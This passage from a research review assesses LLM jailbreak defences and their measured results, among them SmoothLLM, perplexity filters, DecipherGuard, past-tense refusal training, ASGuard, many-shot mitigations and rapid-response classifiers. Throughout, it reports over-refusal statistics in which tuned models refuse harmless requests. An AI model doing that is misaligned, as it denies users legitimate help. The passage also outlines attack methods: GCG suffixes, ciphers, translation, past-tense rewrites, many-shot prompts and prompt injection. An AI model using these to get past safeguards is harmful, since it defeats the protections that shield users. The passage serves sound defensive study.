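Robey and colleagues also tried to adapt GCG to attack SmoothLLM. The random changes and the vote prevent GCG from optimising against the defence directly, so they optimised suffixes against an approximation that scrambles tokens instead of characters. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. The result is encouraging, but they tested only one approximation and one type of attack.

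The defence's main drawbacks are extra computing and lower accuracy. With ten copies, the model has to answer every message ten times, although even two copies cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 98% to about 14%. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed in one continuous block. Changing scattered characters instead reduced it to 64.3%.

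A proposed variant answers the user's original message if the vote finds no jailbreak. Robey and colleagues report that it matched the undefended model on an instruction-following test and still stopped most attacks. As described, though, the variant would also send an attack to the model unchanged whenever some scrambled copies produced refusals. It's hard to see how that could give the low success rates they report, so the description may contain a mistake.

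SmoothLLM needs a judge to decide which answers are harmful. A developer with a good enough judge could more simply use it as an output filter on a single answer, without scrambling the prompt.

Later work replaced the random typos with rewrites that keep the meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that, across three models and three attacks, this balanced safety and ordinary performance better than earlier defences. But such a rewrite can also leave the prompt persuasive, as happened when Zeng and colleagues tried paraphrasing.

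### Do suffixes still work on newer models?

GCG needs access to a model's internal calculations, which companies such as OpenAI don't provide. Attackers therefore optimise a suffix on an open model and hope it also works on closed ones. The original GCG study reported success rates of about 34% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for suffixes optimised on Vicuna. About two months later, Robey and colleagues got 28.7% on GPT-3.5 but only 5.6% on GPT-4. They thought the most plausible explanation was a patch or workaround by OpenAI. In their test, the success rate was below 2% on Claude 1 and Claude 2, and 24.9% on Google's PaLM 2.

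The gap between generations was wider in a 2024 test, where suffixes optimised on another model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to GPT-4o. The 47% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 28.7%, because the suffixes and the scoring differed. In the 2024 test, a perfect suffix filter would have cut the ASR by 47 percentage points on GPT-3.5 Turbo and by one point on GPT-4o. Most of the impressive results for these filters come from models on which the attack still worked.

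A model can be vulnerable to suffix attacks even when suffixes found on other models transfer poorly to it. An attacker who can query the model many times may be able to search for a suffix without access to its internals, and Robey and colleagues cite suffix attacks that reached 100% success on highly capable models. So a filter that takes little compute may still be worth having, as long as suffixes still look like gibberish.

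Perplexity still works very well when the text looks unnatural. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) examined fingerprints, secret prompts that a model's owner can use to recognise it. Some of them come from a method based on GCG. Using a small Llama model to calculate perplexity, the study separated 128 of these strings almost perfectly from real user messages in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The strings weren't jailbreaks, but the comparison with real messages fills a gap in the 2023 tests.

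### Decoding a request before checking it

A ciphered request also looks unusual, and Alon and Kamfonas suggested trying their perplexity method on ciphers and Base64. But blocking every unusual string would also block harmless code and data. Translated requests are even harder to flag by appearance, because a request in Zulu is normal text to a Zulu speaker. A more precise defence decodes or translates the message into plain English and then checks the content.

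*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, September 2025) describes a filter built from Llama Guard, an open input classifier with 8 billion parameters. The work was part of a collaboration with the toll-road operator Transurban on a customer assistant. Llama Guard itself caught 81.64% of harmful requests in plain form, but only 57.48% once the researchers had disguised them with ten kinds of jailbreak. It caught 2.55% of the requests in Base64.

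DecipherGuard tries to decode each message before passing it to this classifier. It first tries Base64. If that fails, it uses a language detector to check for Zulu and, if it finds any, translates the message into English with Google's translation service. Otherwise, it tries every possible Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet, and looks for a version that reads as English.

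Yang and colleagues also trained the classifier on 940 jailbreak prompts spread evenly over the ten attacks. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which left the original model unchanged and trained a small set of about 4 million additional parameters. The training took 58 minutes on two consumer graphics cards.

The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each version caught.

| Attack | Llama Guard | DecipherGuard |
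|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |
| All ten attacks | 57.48% | 94.05% |

The paper's introduction gives the overall rate as 92.09% instead of 94.05%, without explaining the difference. Yang and colleagues' combined score for detection and false alarms implies that DecipherGuard flagged only about 1% of 2,000 harmless prompts. The overall rate measures detection. The main model might still have refused the 6% of attacks that DecipherGuard missed, so the ASR could be lower than 6%.

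Most of the improvement came from the training. The classifier caught 76.23% of the attacks with decoding alone, 92.31% with training alone, and 94.05% with both.

That is surprising for a system named after its decoder. Base64, Caesar and Zulu prompts made up 30% of the test. Even if the trained classifier caught every attack of the other seven kinds, it must have flagged at least 74% of these prompts without decoding them. It may have learned to interpret them. It may also have learned to treat Base64 or Zulu itself as a sign of an attack, because the paper describes training only on jailbreaks, all labelled unsafe.

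DecipherGuard's 1% false-alarm rate was measured on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary English instructions. A fairer test would include harmless questions in Zulu and harmless strings in Base64, because without them the study doesn't show whether the filter would block such prompts by mistake.

Decoding has the advantage of being predictable. A developer knows which three codes DecipherGuard can undo and that it has no decoder for any others. Adding more codes slows the check only a little. The decoding step added 37.7 milliseconds to a typical check of 333 milliseconds, nearly all of it for the Caesar cipher. Those figures are medians, and only about 8% of the prompts in the timing test were in Zulu, so they don't show how long a check takes when the message needs translation.

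Yang and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on the same ten attacks. The test used new prompts in the same formats, so the 94.05% result doesn't show how the classifier would do against an unfamiliar format.

### Attacks that look normal

Filters based on form cannot detect an attack that looks like ordinary writing. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier caught almost every suffix in its test, but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people. Those jailbreaks had perplexities similar to those of normal text, as most persuasion and role-play prompts probably do.

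More recent tests showed the same divide. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a perplexity filter for Gemini 1.5, a model Google has since replaced. The attacks were prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against one that produces readable text.

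Yang and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on ten kinds of jailbreak, and it caught only 28.67% of the attacks. They describe setting its threshold to keep false alarms to an acceptable level, such as 1%, but their combined score implies that it flagged about 27% of the harmless prompts, so on that mixture of formats it was little better than flagging prompts at random.

Attackers can also make a suffix look less like gibberish. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) found in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* that a perplexity filter perfectly separated known suffixes from ordinary prompts but failed against attacks adapted to it.

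By 2026, suffix attacks that read naturally had become a distinct research subject. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, note that such attacks can have the same overall perplexity as a normal prompt. A windowed filter may still detect a spike in perplexity, but a single spike is weak evidence of an attack, since an unusual name or a line of code could also produce one.

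The detector CPD Online looks for a sustained rise in the main model's uncertainty about each next token. It takes its baseline from the developer's system prompt. As the model reads the user's message, a running total rises when uncertainty is above the baseline and falls when it isn't. An isolated spike soon fades, but a suffix that keeps uncertainty high eventually sets off the alarm. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* also works at the token level, scoring each token together with its context.

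Both methods still depend on some part of the prompt being harder to predict than normal text. That is a reasonable expectation for a suffix produced by an algorithm, even a fairly fluent one, but a persuasive request that a person has written in plain English throughout may contain no such part.

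## Can a model be trained to refuse one attack format?

A tense attack is a question in ordinary English, so a filter that looks for odd text can't detect it. A developer can instead fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on attacks in that format paired with refusals.

How well a model can be trained to refuse an attack depends heavily on the attack's format. After training on a few hundred examples, one model refused almost every past-tense attack in a test, but it also began to refuse many harmless requests. Anthropic found that training against many-shot attacks mostly meant that the attacker had to write a longer prompt.

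### Training on past-tense requests

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench as questions about the past. They allowed 20 attempts per request, each with a new rewrite, and used GPT-4 as the judge. On GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 1% for direct requests and 88% for past-tense ones, with 57% of requests succeeding on the first past-tense attempt. The rate rose from 0% to 74% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

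All of these models are now out of date, as are OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on which the attack succeeded 84% and 78% of the time. These rates overstate how useful many of the o1 models' answers were to an attacker. Some, for example, gave general advice on how to write an article instead of the article itself.

The researchers think past-tense rewrites work because refusal training examples contain too few questions about the past, a case of mismatched generalisation. Future-tense rewrites worked less well, with an ASR of 61% on GPT-4o, 25% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This may be because training data contains more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or because models treat questions about history as more innocent.

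If the attack works because the training data lacked past-tense examples, adding them should stop it. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal. They kept the other 50 requests for testing. They also mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. They varied the number of these conversations but kept the same 394 refusals in every version of the training set. The approximate numbers in the table are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

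| Refusals as a share of training data | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | none | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

The model had not seen the 50 test requests in training, so it must have learned something more general than a list of specific requests to refuse. The difference between 0% and 2% is a single request, which is too small to be meaningful. The 74% appears to be measured on all 100 requests, so the comparison is slightly uneven, but not enough to matter.

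The over-refusal figures come from JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests, which are harder than everyday questions because they cover the same topics as the harmful ones. Raising the share of refusals in the training data from 5% to 30% almost tripled over-refusal and did not lower the ASR, which was already zero. The refusals were the same in both cases, so over-refusal probably rose because the model saw fewer examples of normal helpfulness.

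The 2% version arguably has the best trade-off. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compare it with Llama 3 8B, which had a similar ASR of 27% but refused 19% of the harmless requests. They think more data would improve the trade-off further. The kind of data probably matters too, because their ordinary conversations came from a general collection. Harmless questions about the history of weapons or crime would more directly teach the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

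The paper also describes no test on harmless requests rewritten in the past tense, so its over-refusal figures don't show how the tuned model would treat a student asking how armies made gunpowder. The defence seems most likely to inconvenience students and historians.

The researchers also tested the tuned models only on direct and past-tense requests. They left out even future-tense rewrites, which had worked on a quarter of requests to the same model before tuning. The 0% result is good evidence that a developer can block past-tense attacks, but it doesn't show whether the tuning works against role-play, ciphers or any other format.

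Some evidence on that wider question comes from R2D2, an open model whose developers trained it to resist GCG's gibberish suffixes. Its ASR was 23% for direct requests and 98% for past-tense ones, the highest of any model in the study. With a second judge, Llama 3 70B, the rise was smaller, from 21% to 56%. Training against suffixes clearly didn't protect R2D2 from a change of tense. It is harder to say whether the training helped at all, because the researchers didn't test the same model without it, and a model that answers 23% of direct requests was not very safe to begin with.

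### Repairing the components that respond to tense

Fine-tuning on refusals doesn't specify which part of the model should change. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) tried to find and repair the attention heads responsible for the tense weakness. Attention heads carry information from one position in a text to another, and a small language model has hundreds of them.

ASGuard works as follows:

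1. Collect requests that the model refuses directly but answers in the past tense, along with others that it refuses in both forms.
2. Trace which attention heads contribute to the answer in each case, and select the heads that matter only when the attack succeeds.
3. Keep the model's existing parameters fixed and learn a multiplier for each number that the selected heads produce, so that the model refuses the attacks. If a head produces the numbers h₁, h₂ and so on, the rest of the model now receives s₁h₁, s₂h₂ and so on.
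4. With the multipliers in place, fine-tune the model on refusals.
5. Remove the multipliers.

The fourth step makes the model learn to refuse while the weak route is suppressed, so the new behaviour shouldn't depend on that route. When Park and colleagues repeated the tracing on the repaired Llama model, most of the heads on their original list no longer appeared.

The selected heads seem related to tense, though the evidence is modest. On Llama, a simple classifier using the best single head's output distinguished past from present about 77% of the time. Switching off the selected heads reduced the ASR by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with one or two points for random heads. Most of the weakness must therefore lie elsewhere or involve many parts at once.

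The tests used four small open models, 20 rewrites per request and GPT-4.1 as the judge. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned each model in the ordinary way, with refusals making up 5% or 30% of the data. Each cell below gives the past-tense ASR followed by the over-refusal rate. The over-refusal prompts come from the hard section of OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the over-refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see.

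| Model | No defence | 5% refusals | 30% refusals | ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% / 28.9% | 21% / 50.8% | 3% / 80.3% | 8% / 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% / 12.9% | 47% / 38.8% | 0% / 98.5% | 8% / 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% / 70.5% | 0% / 89.0% | 0% / 94.9% | 19% / 88.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% / 43.5% | 21% / 57.9% | 8% / 91.8% | 9% / 69.2% |

Over-refusal more than doubled on Llama and rose more than fivefold on Qwen, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract describing ASGuard as "minimizing over refusal". The description is fair only in comparison with heavy fine-tuning. On OLMo, ASGuard matched the ASR of the 30% mixture while refusing far fewer harmless prompts. On Llama, it looks more like a trade-off, with lower over-refusal than the 30% mixture but a higher ASR.

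ASGuard's clearer advantage is that it barely affected general knowledge. On Gemma, the 5% mixture eliminated the attack but cut the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 72.2 to 43.1. With ASGuard, the score stayed at 72.2.

The same training recipe can also affect models very differently. Training with a 5% share of refusals reduced the attack success rate to zero on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma, but only from 51% to 47% on Qwen. The training details differed between the two studies, but results varied widely even among the four models in Park and colleagues' study.

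There are two reasons to be careful with ASGuard's 8% on Llama and Qwen. First, the researchers used the same 100 JailbreakBench requests to find the heads, train the multipliers and test the result, so these models may have had an easier test than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Second, the repaired models refuse so much more often that it's difficult to credit the improvement to a precise repair. The same problem affects the paper's test on other formats. On the repaired Llama, the success rate of GCG fell from 15% to 1%, and that of LogiBreak, which restates requests in formal logic, fell from 30% to 15%. Either a better grasp of harmful intent or a greater reluctance to answer anything that sounds dangerous could explain these drops.

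### The power law behind many-shot attacks

Unlike a tense attack, which is either in the training data or not, a many-shot attack has a length that the attacker can increase. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) measured how the attack's success rate rises with the number of invented dialogues. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, requests for help with deception succeeded about 1% of the time after 8 dialogues, 18% after 32, 37% after 64 and 73% after 205. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. These models are long out of date, but the pattern in the results has shaped most later work on the defence.

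To describe the pattern, the researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to particular harmful answers. This can reveal a change in a model's resistance even while the attack still almost always fails. They found that the results followed a power law:

E[ −log P(harmful answer | n dialogues) ] = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer, so lower values are worse for the defender. A value of 4.6 corresponds to a probability of 1%, a value of 1 to about 37%, and a value of 0 to certainty. On the right, C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the value falls as dialogues are added, and K is the floor it cannot fall below. If K is zero, the law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, with C setting its height and α its slope.

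An invented example shows why the slope matters. Suppose that C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0, and that the attack becomes a serious problem when the value falls to 1. The value is then 8/√n, which falls from 8 with one dialogue to 4 with four dialogues, 2 with 16 and 1 with 64.

| Change to the model | C | α | Dialogues needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Double C | 16 | 0.5 | 256 |
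| Halve α | 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 |

With K at zero, reaching 1 takes C^(1/α) dialogues. Doubling C multiplies that number by four in this example, while halving α squares it. If α fell to zero, adding dialogues would have no effect.

Anil and colleagues' longest attacks on this kind of request used nearly 70,000 tokens for 205 dialogues, or around 340 tokens each. At that rate, 256 dialogues would take about 87,000 tokens and 4,096 would take about 1.4 million. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post that accompanied the research, noted that some models could already accept a million tokens or more. An attacker in the example could therefore easily get around a doubling of C but would struggle with a halving of α.

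### What training changed

Training mostly changed C. The researchers first looked at Anthropic's general safety training, which uses both supervised learning, where the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning, where it receives scores for its own answers. Both made a harmful answer less likely at the start, but adding more dialogues still raised that likelihood at much the same rate.

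The researchers then trained on the attack itself. In the supervised version, they trained the model to give harmless answers to prompts containing up to ten invented dialogues. Some prompts contained harmful dialogues and others harmless ones, so that the model would learn to answer properly whatever came before. In the reinforcement-learning version, which used a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family, many-shot prompts replaced the usual harmlessness training prompts, and harmful answers received low scores.

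Neither version changed α much. C rose, K did not change significantly, and adding more dialogues still made harmful answers more likely. Anthropic wrote that this kind of training had "merely delayed the jailbreak".

The likely reason is that many-shot attacks exploit an ability that developers want to keep. This ability is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations. Anil and colleagues found that in-context learning on harmless tasks followed the same kind of power law as the attack. If the same mechanism produces both, removing it to stop the attack would also remove in-context learning. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family, which learned faster from examples, also had a higher α on the attack.

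An attacker can also undo some of the gain in C. Combining many-shot prompts with an instruction to begin the answer agreeably reduced the number of dialogues the attack needed. Replacing the usual speaker labels with others, such as "Question" and "Answer", changed C but not α, and if anything made the attack stronger.

The experiments don't prove that training can never flatten the slope. The supervised training used prompts with at most ten dialogues and the tests used at most 30, so the conclusion about prompts with hundreds of dialogues is an extrapolation. Anil and colleagues left open the possibility that qualitatively different training would do better.

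### A later attempt that flattened the slope

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reported a much better result on Llama 3.1 8B. It combined fine-tuning with input sanitisation, which removes certain text from the user's message before it reaches the model.

Chat models use special markers to identify who is speaking. An attacker who can insert these markers can make an invented dialogue look just like a real one. A company that hosts the model can strip them from user input, which forces the attacker to make up speaker labels instead. This protects only hosted models, because someone running an open model on their own computer can skip the step.

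Many of the roughly 4,000 training examples were many-shot attacks that ended in a proper answer. Half of these attacks used the real markers, and the other half used invented labels. The rest of the examples were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve in-context learning. Each attack contained at least 8 dialogues, with a maximum of 49 for harmful questions and 65 for insults.

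For the final test, the researchers used 100 attacks from each of four collections. In three collections the invented assistant answers harmful questions, and in the fourth it insults the user. Most prompts contained 48 dialogues, but those in the third collection had 28. The table gives the share of inappropriate answers, averaged over two judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo.

| Collection | No defence | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
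|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful questions, second set | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, third set | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Sanitisation alone was enough for the harmful questions but not for the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect it worked partly because the model was too small to interpret the invented labels. A larger model probably could, as Claude 2.0 evidently did in the earlier study.

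Fine-tuning also greatly flattened the slope, contrary to what Anil and colleagues had found. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to the training examples with invented labels, without which their model didn't generalise beyond its training set. But the length of the test attacks relative to the training attacks could matter just as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten dialogues and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery tested on up to 48 after training on attacks at least that long, so their model was never tested on an attack longer than those used in training.

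For the first set of harmful questions, their own projection suggests that fine-tuning delays jailbreaks rather than preventing them. A slight slope remained after fine-tuning, and they estimate that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 dialogues, or about 32,000 tokens. That is four times the length available in their experiment but well within the context limits of many commercial models. They suggest that training on longer attacks might solve the problem, which is plausible but untested.

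The side effects were small compared with those of the tense defences. Over-refusal fell on 200 hard harmless prompts from OR-Bench. The MT-Bench score went from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference well within chance, and the model learned a new task from examples in the prompt as well as before. The only clear loss was in long, ordinary conversations, where each judge, shown both models' answers side by side, preferred the original model's 53% of the time and the tuned model's about 20% of the time. The researchers think the tuned model had lost some of its explanatory style and that more varied training conversations would help.

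Training on harmful dialogues may miss another version of the attack. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) compared a base model, which has had no training as an assistant, with instruction-tuned models.

The tuned models resisted 512 harmful dialogues better but were more vulnerable to a harmful request after 512 harmless ones. The comparison concerns general training, not a defence aimed at many-shot attacks, and the pattern needs further investigation, according to the paper. If the pattern holds, prompt length can weaken a model's safety training even when the dialogues are harmless.

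### Adding a warning or a refusal to the prompt

Anthropic had more success with changing the prompt than with training. Its post describes methods that classify and modify a prompt before the model sees it, one of which cut the ASR from 61% to 2%. According to the paper, that method placed one warning before the user's prompt and another after it, without using a classifier. The warnings told the model that the question might be a trick and that it could refuse. This is similar to the self-reminder that Xie and colleagues had tested against role-play.

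The test used Claude 2.0 and prompts with 205 dialogues. According to the main text, the requests were all about deception, but an appendix describes 256 questions from all four categories of harm. The appendix is probably right, because the attack's success rate without the defence was closer to the 59% average for all four categories than to the 73% for deception, both reported elsewhere in the paper. A version of Claude 2.0 judged the responses and agreed with human labels 98% of the time, so the true success rate with the defence could easily be a little above or below 2%.

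Anil and colleagues also tried putting 20 examples of refusals before the prompt, which reduced the attack success rate only from 61% to 54%. They didn't measure how the warnings affected the model's usefulness or test an attack written to counter them.

The warning may not work as well on other models. *PANDAS* (2025), which introduces a stronger many-shot attack, tests the self-reminder on Llama 3.1 8B. The reminder helped against short attacks, became less effective as the number of dialogues grew, and made the attack more successful at 128 dialogues. The wording and the model both differed from those in Anthropic's test, so it isn't clear which explains the different result.

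The position of a refusal example in the prompt seems to matter a great deal. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeEnd, a method that adds a single example of a harmful request and a refusal after the user's question. On Llama 3.1 8B, the many-shot ASR was 58.0% with the example at the start of the prompt, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end. The table gives the paper's results on HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests, with a version of Llama Guard as the judge.

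| Model | No defence | Ten refusals added to the prompt | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

Two methods that fine-tune a model against multi-turn attacks left the ASR on Llama at 25% and 28%, much higher than the single example did. A defence could lower the ASR by less on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the attack worked only about a tenth of the time without one. Both models are more recent than Claude 2.0, though neither is among the strongest of 2026.

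The paper labels these as 32-dialogue results, but in its separate test of longer prompts, Llama's 63.5% appears at 64 dialogues and Qwen's 39.5% at 256. The undefended rates for those two models may therefore be peaks from longer attacks. In the separate test, SafeEnd kept the attack success rate at or below 4.2% on four models with up to 256 dialogues. Two of those models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, had undefended rates that reached only 10.7% and 12.1%.

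SafeEnd seems to have little effect on ordinary use. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound unsafe, Llama's over-refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% with SafeEnd, while the rate with one of the fine-tuning methods was 28.0%. Scores on ordinary benchmarks fell by less than a point. However, the test used standard many-shot attacks, and an attacker who knew that a refusal would follow the question could write the question with that in mind.

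## Can a defence be built from a handful of examples of a new attack?

Most of the trained defences described so far needed hundreds or thousands of examples of an attack that researchers already understood. A developer who has just discovered a new jailbreak may have only one example. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to start from that one example.

Peng and colleagues start from the poor record of defences meant to stop every attack. Representation rerouting is a training method that tries to remove a model's ability to produce harmful answers, and people publicly broke it within hours of its release. In image recognition, a decade of work on similar attacks had brought little progress. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that developers accept that new jailbreaks will appear, watch for them, and block each whole class after seeing a few examples of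 it.

### Turning one example into a thousand

The procedure has three steps:

1. Find a jailbreak that has worked on the deployed system.
2. Have a language model summarise the jailbreak's strategy and write new prompts that apply it to other harmful requests, with about 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. Update the defence using the original example, the variants and a collection of harmless prompts.

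The variants are needed because a single jailbreak contains many details that are incidental to how it works. If the only example is a thriller screenplay about identity theft, a classifier trained on it might learn to block screenplays, thrillers or any mention of identity theft. Variants that keep the fictional frame but change the crime make it easier for the classifier to learn what the attacks have in common.

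To test the idea, the researchers built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, from six attack strategies. Each has a held-out variant.

| Strategy | Version the defence could learn from | Held-out variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model keeps revising the request | Adds misspellings, stray characters and translated words |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in an unfinished table or program | Hides it in an unfinished paragraph |
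| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add warnings instead of refusing | Also asks for an agreeable opening |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with invented dialogues | Uses more dialogues |
| Crescendo | Approaches the subject over several turns | Also encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Uses a Caesar cipher or numerical character codes | Uses Morse code |

The target models were GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all now out of date. Each had the input classifier Llama Guard 2 in front of it, so an attack had to get past both the classifier and the model. The ordinary many-shot attack never got past Llama Guard 2, so the researchers altered it. The altered version never worked on GPT-4o, so the results for that model cover only five strategies.

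The harmful requests came from AdvBench. The researchers used one set of 100 for the observed examples, another for the test on the same strategies and a third for the test on held-out variants. AdvBench contains near-duplicates, so the sets may still overlap in substance, which would make the tests somewhat easier.

### Five ways to update the defence

The researchers compared five versions of the last step:

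- **Text patterns:** Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a pattern of characters to match each example and variant, and the system blocks any prompt that fits one of the patterns.
- **Classifier fine-tuning:** Llama Guard 2 receives further training on roughly 6,000 jailbreaks and the same number of harmless prompts.
- **Embedding classifier:** A small statistical model learns to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.
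- **Few-shot classifier:** Llama Guard 2 sees the five known jailbreaks or variants most similar to the new prompt before it decides.
- **Defensive suffix:** Claude writes a short reminder to counter each known attack, and the system adds a reminder to the user's prompt according to which known attack it resembles.

Classifier fine-tuning worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on the held-out variants. These are relative reductions, so a 50% success rate would fall to 0.2% in the first case and 3.2% in the second.

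Text patterns also did well on the same strategies, cutting attack success more than 15-fold with one example, but they did much worse on the held-out variants, since a pattern written to match a Caesar cipher is unlikely to match Morse code. The embedding classifier also lost much of its effect on these variants, while the few-shot classifier lost less. The defensive suffix sometimes did better on the held-out variants than on the originals, perhaps because a reminder to think about a request depends less on how the request looks.

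The 99.6% and 93.6% are averages over the three target models, not figures for GPT-4o, whose own results the paper gives only as graphs.

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts from WildChat, though Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable. Classifier fine-tuning caused the smallest increase, partly because the researchers adjusted the blocking threshold after training to keep the refusal rate where it had been. They also took the harmless training prompts from WildChat, and acknowledge that some of the benefit may come from fitting the classifier to that collection.

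In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) repeated the fine-tuning with a newer classifier, Llama Guard 4. They started from 300 examples, rather than one, of each of three strategies, and the fine-tuned classifier flagged almost none of a set of exam questions. Neither test shows much about how the classifiers handle harmless prompts that resemble an attack.

### More variants or a better generator?

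Training on more variants greatly reduced attack success. With one observed example per strategy and no variants, classifier fine-tuning left an average attack success rate of 12% across the two test sets. With 1,000 attempts at writing variants per strategy, the rate was about 1.3%. The researchers repeated examples when they had too few, so the training set was the same size in both cases. The improvement must therefore have come from variety, not extra training.

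The choice of generator mattered less. The models ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, and replacing the weakest with the strongest cut the remaining attack success rate against one defence by about 40%, though some of the steps in between raised it. The other four defences hardly benefited.

One likely reason is that the task is fairly easy, since the generator only has to copy an existing attack and change the request. Peng and colleagues also suggest that a model's safety training may interfere, so a model that scores better on general tests isn't always a better generator. Huang and colleagues ran into this problem when GPT and Claude models refused to write variants at all.

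Some of the variants were faulty. One was meant to be a request for a bomb made from household items but came out as a request for an emergency warning signal made from them. The paper describes no step for removing such failures, so the classifier was probably trained on them as attacks. This may not raise the attack success rate, but it could lead the classifier to block the format whatever the request. The harmless half of the training data would do little to correct this, because it consisted of ordinary user messages, few of which would have used an attack format for an innocent purpose.

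### What the benchmark takes for granted

Blocking held-out variants of an attack shows that a defence generalises within a family, but not that it generalises to new families. For example, a classifier trained to block Caesar ciphers that also blocks Morse code has generalised from one encoding attack to another. Training on one family may give some protection against others, but rapid response does not guarantee it, and an entirely different kind of attack could work until someone noticed it.

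Some variants were also very close to the originals. Llama Guard 2 can process only 8,192 tokens, so the researchers removed the middle of any prompt that was too long. Adding more dialogues to a many-shot attack that already exceeded the limit would have changed the classifier's input very little.

The variants only approximate an adaptive attack, because the researchers chose the changes in advance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew how the defence worked might find ways to exploit it. But an attacker who makes hundreds of attempts gives the developer as many chances to spot the attack.

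That depends on whether the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak. The benchmark assumes that a developer can detect harmful answers after sending them to the user, but not while the model is writing them. This is partly reasonable, because a thorough check may be too slow or expensive to run on every answer before the user sees it, and human review certainly would be. But the benchmark provides the defence with attacks already known to have succeeded, so it doesn't test detection. If the monitoring system missed a harmful answer, perhaps because the answer was itself encoded, the update would not start.

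### Spotting an attack by its unfamiliarity

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to detect new attacks without examining the model's answers. Their classifier, from the same collaboration with Transurban as DecipherGuard, is based on GPT-2 and has only 137 million parameters. It labels each prompt safe or unsafe, and also measures how far the prompt is from anything in its ordinary training data:

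d(x) = the smaller of d_safe(x) and d_unsafe(x), where d_c(x) = √[ (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ]

Here f(x) is the list of numbers that represents prompt x inside the classifier, and μ_c is the average of those lists over the training prompts with label c. The matrix Σ records how the numbers usually vary, so a difference counts for more in directions where prompts vary little. A large d(x) means the prompt resembles neither the usual safe prompts nor the usual unsafe ones. In the best-performing version, any prompt that scores higher than 99% of the ordinary training prompts counts as unfamiliar and triggers an update.

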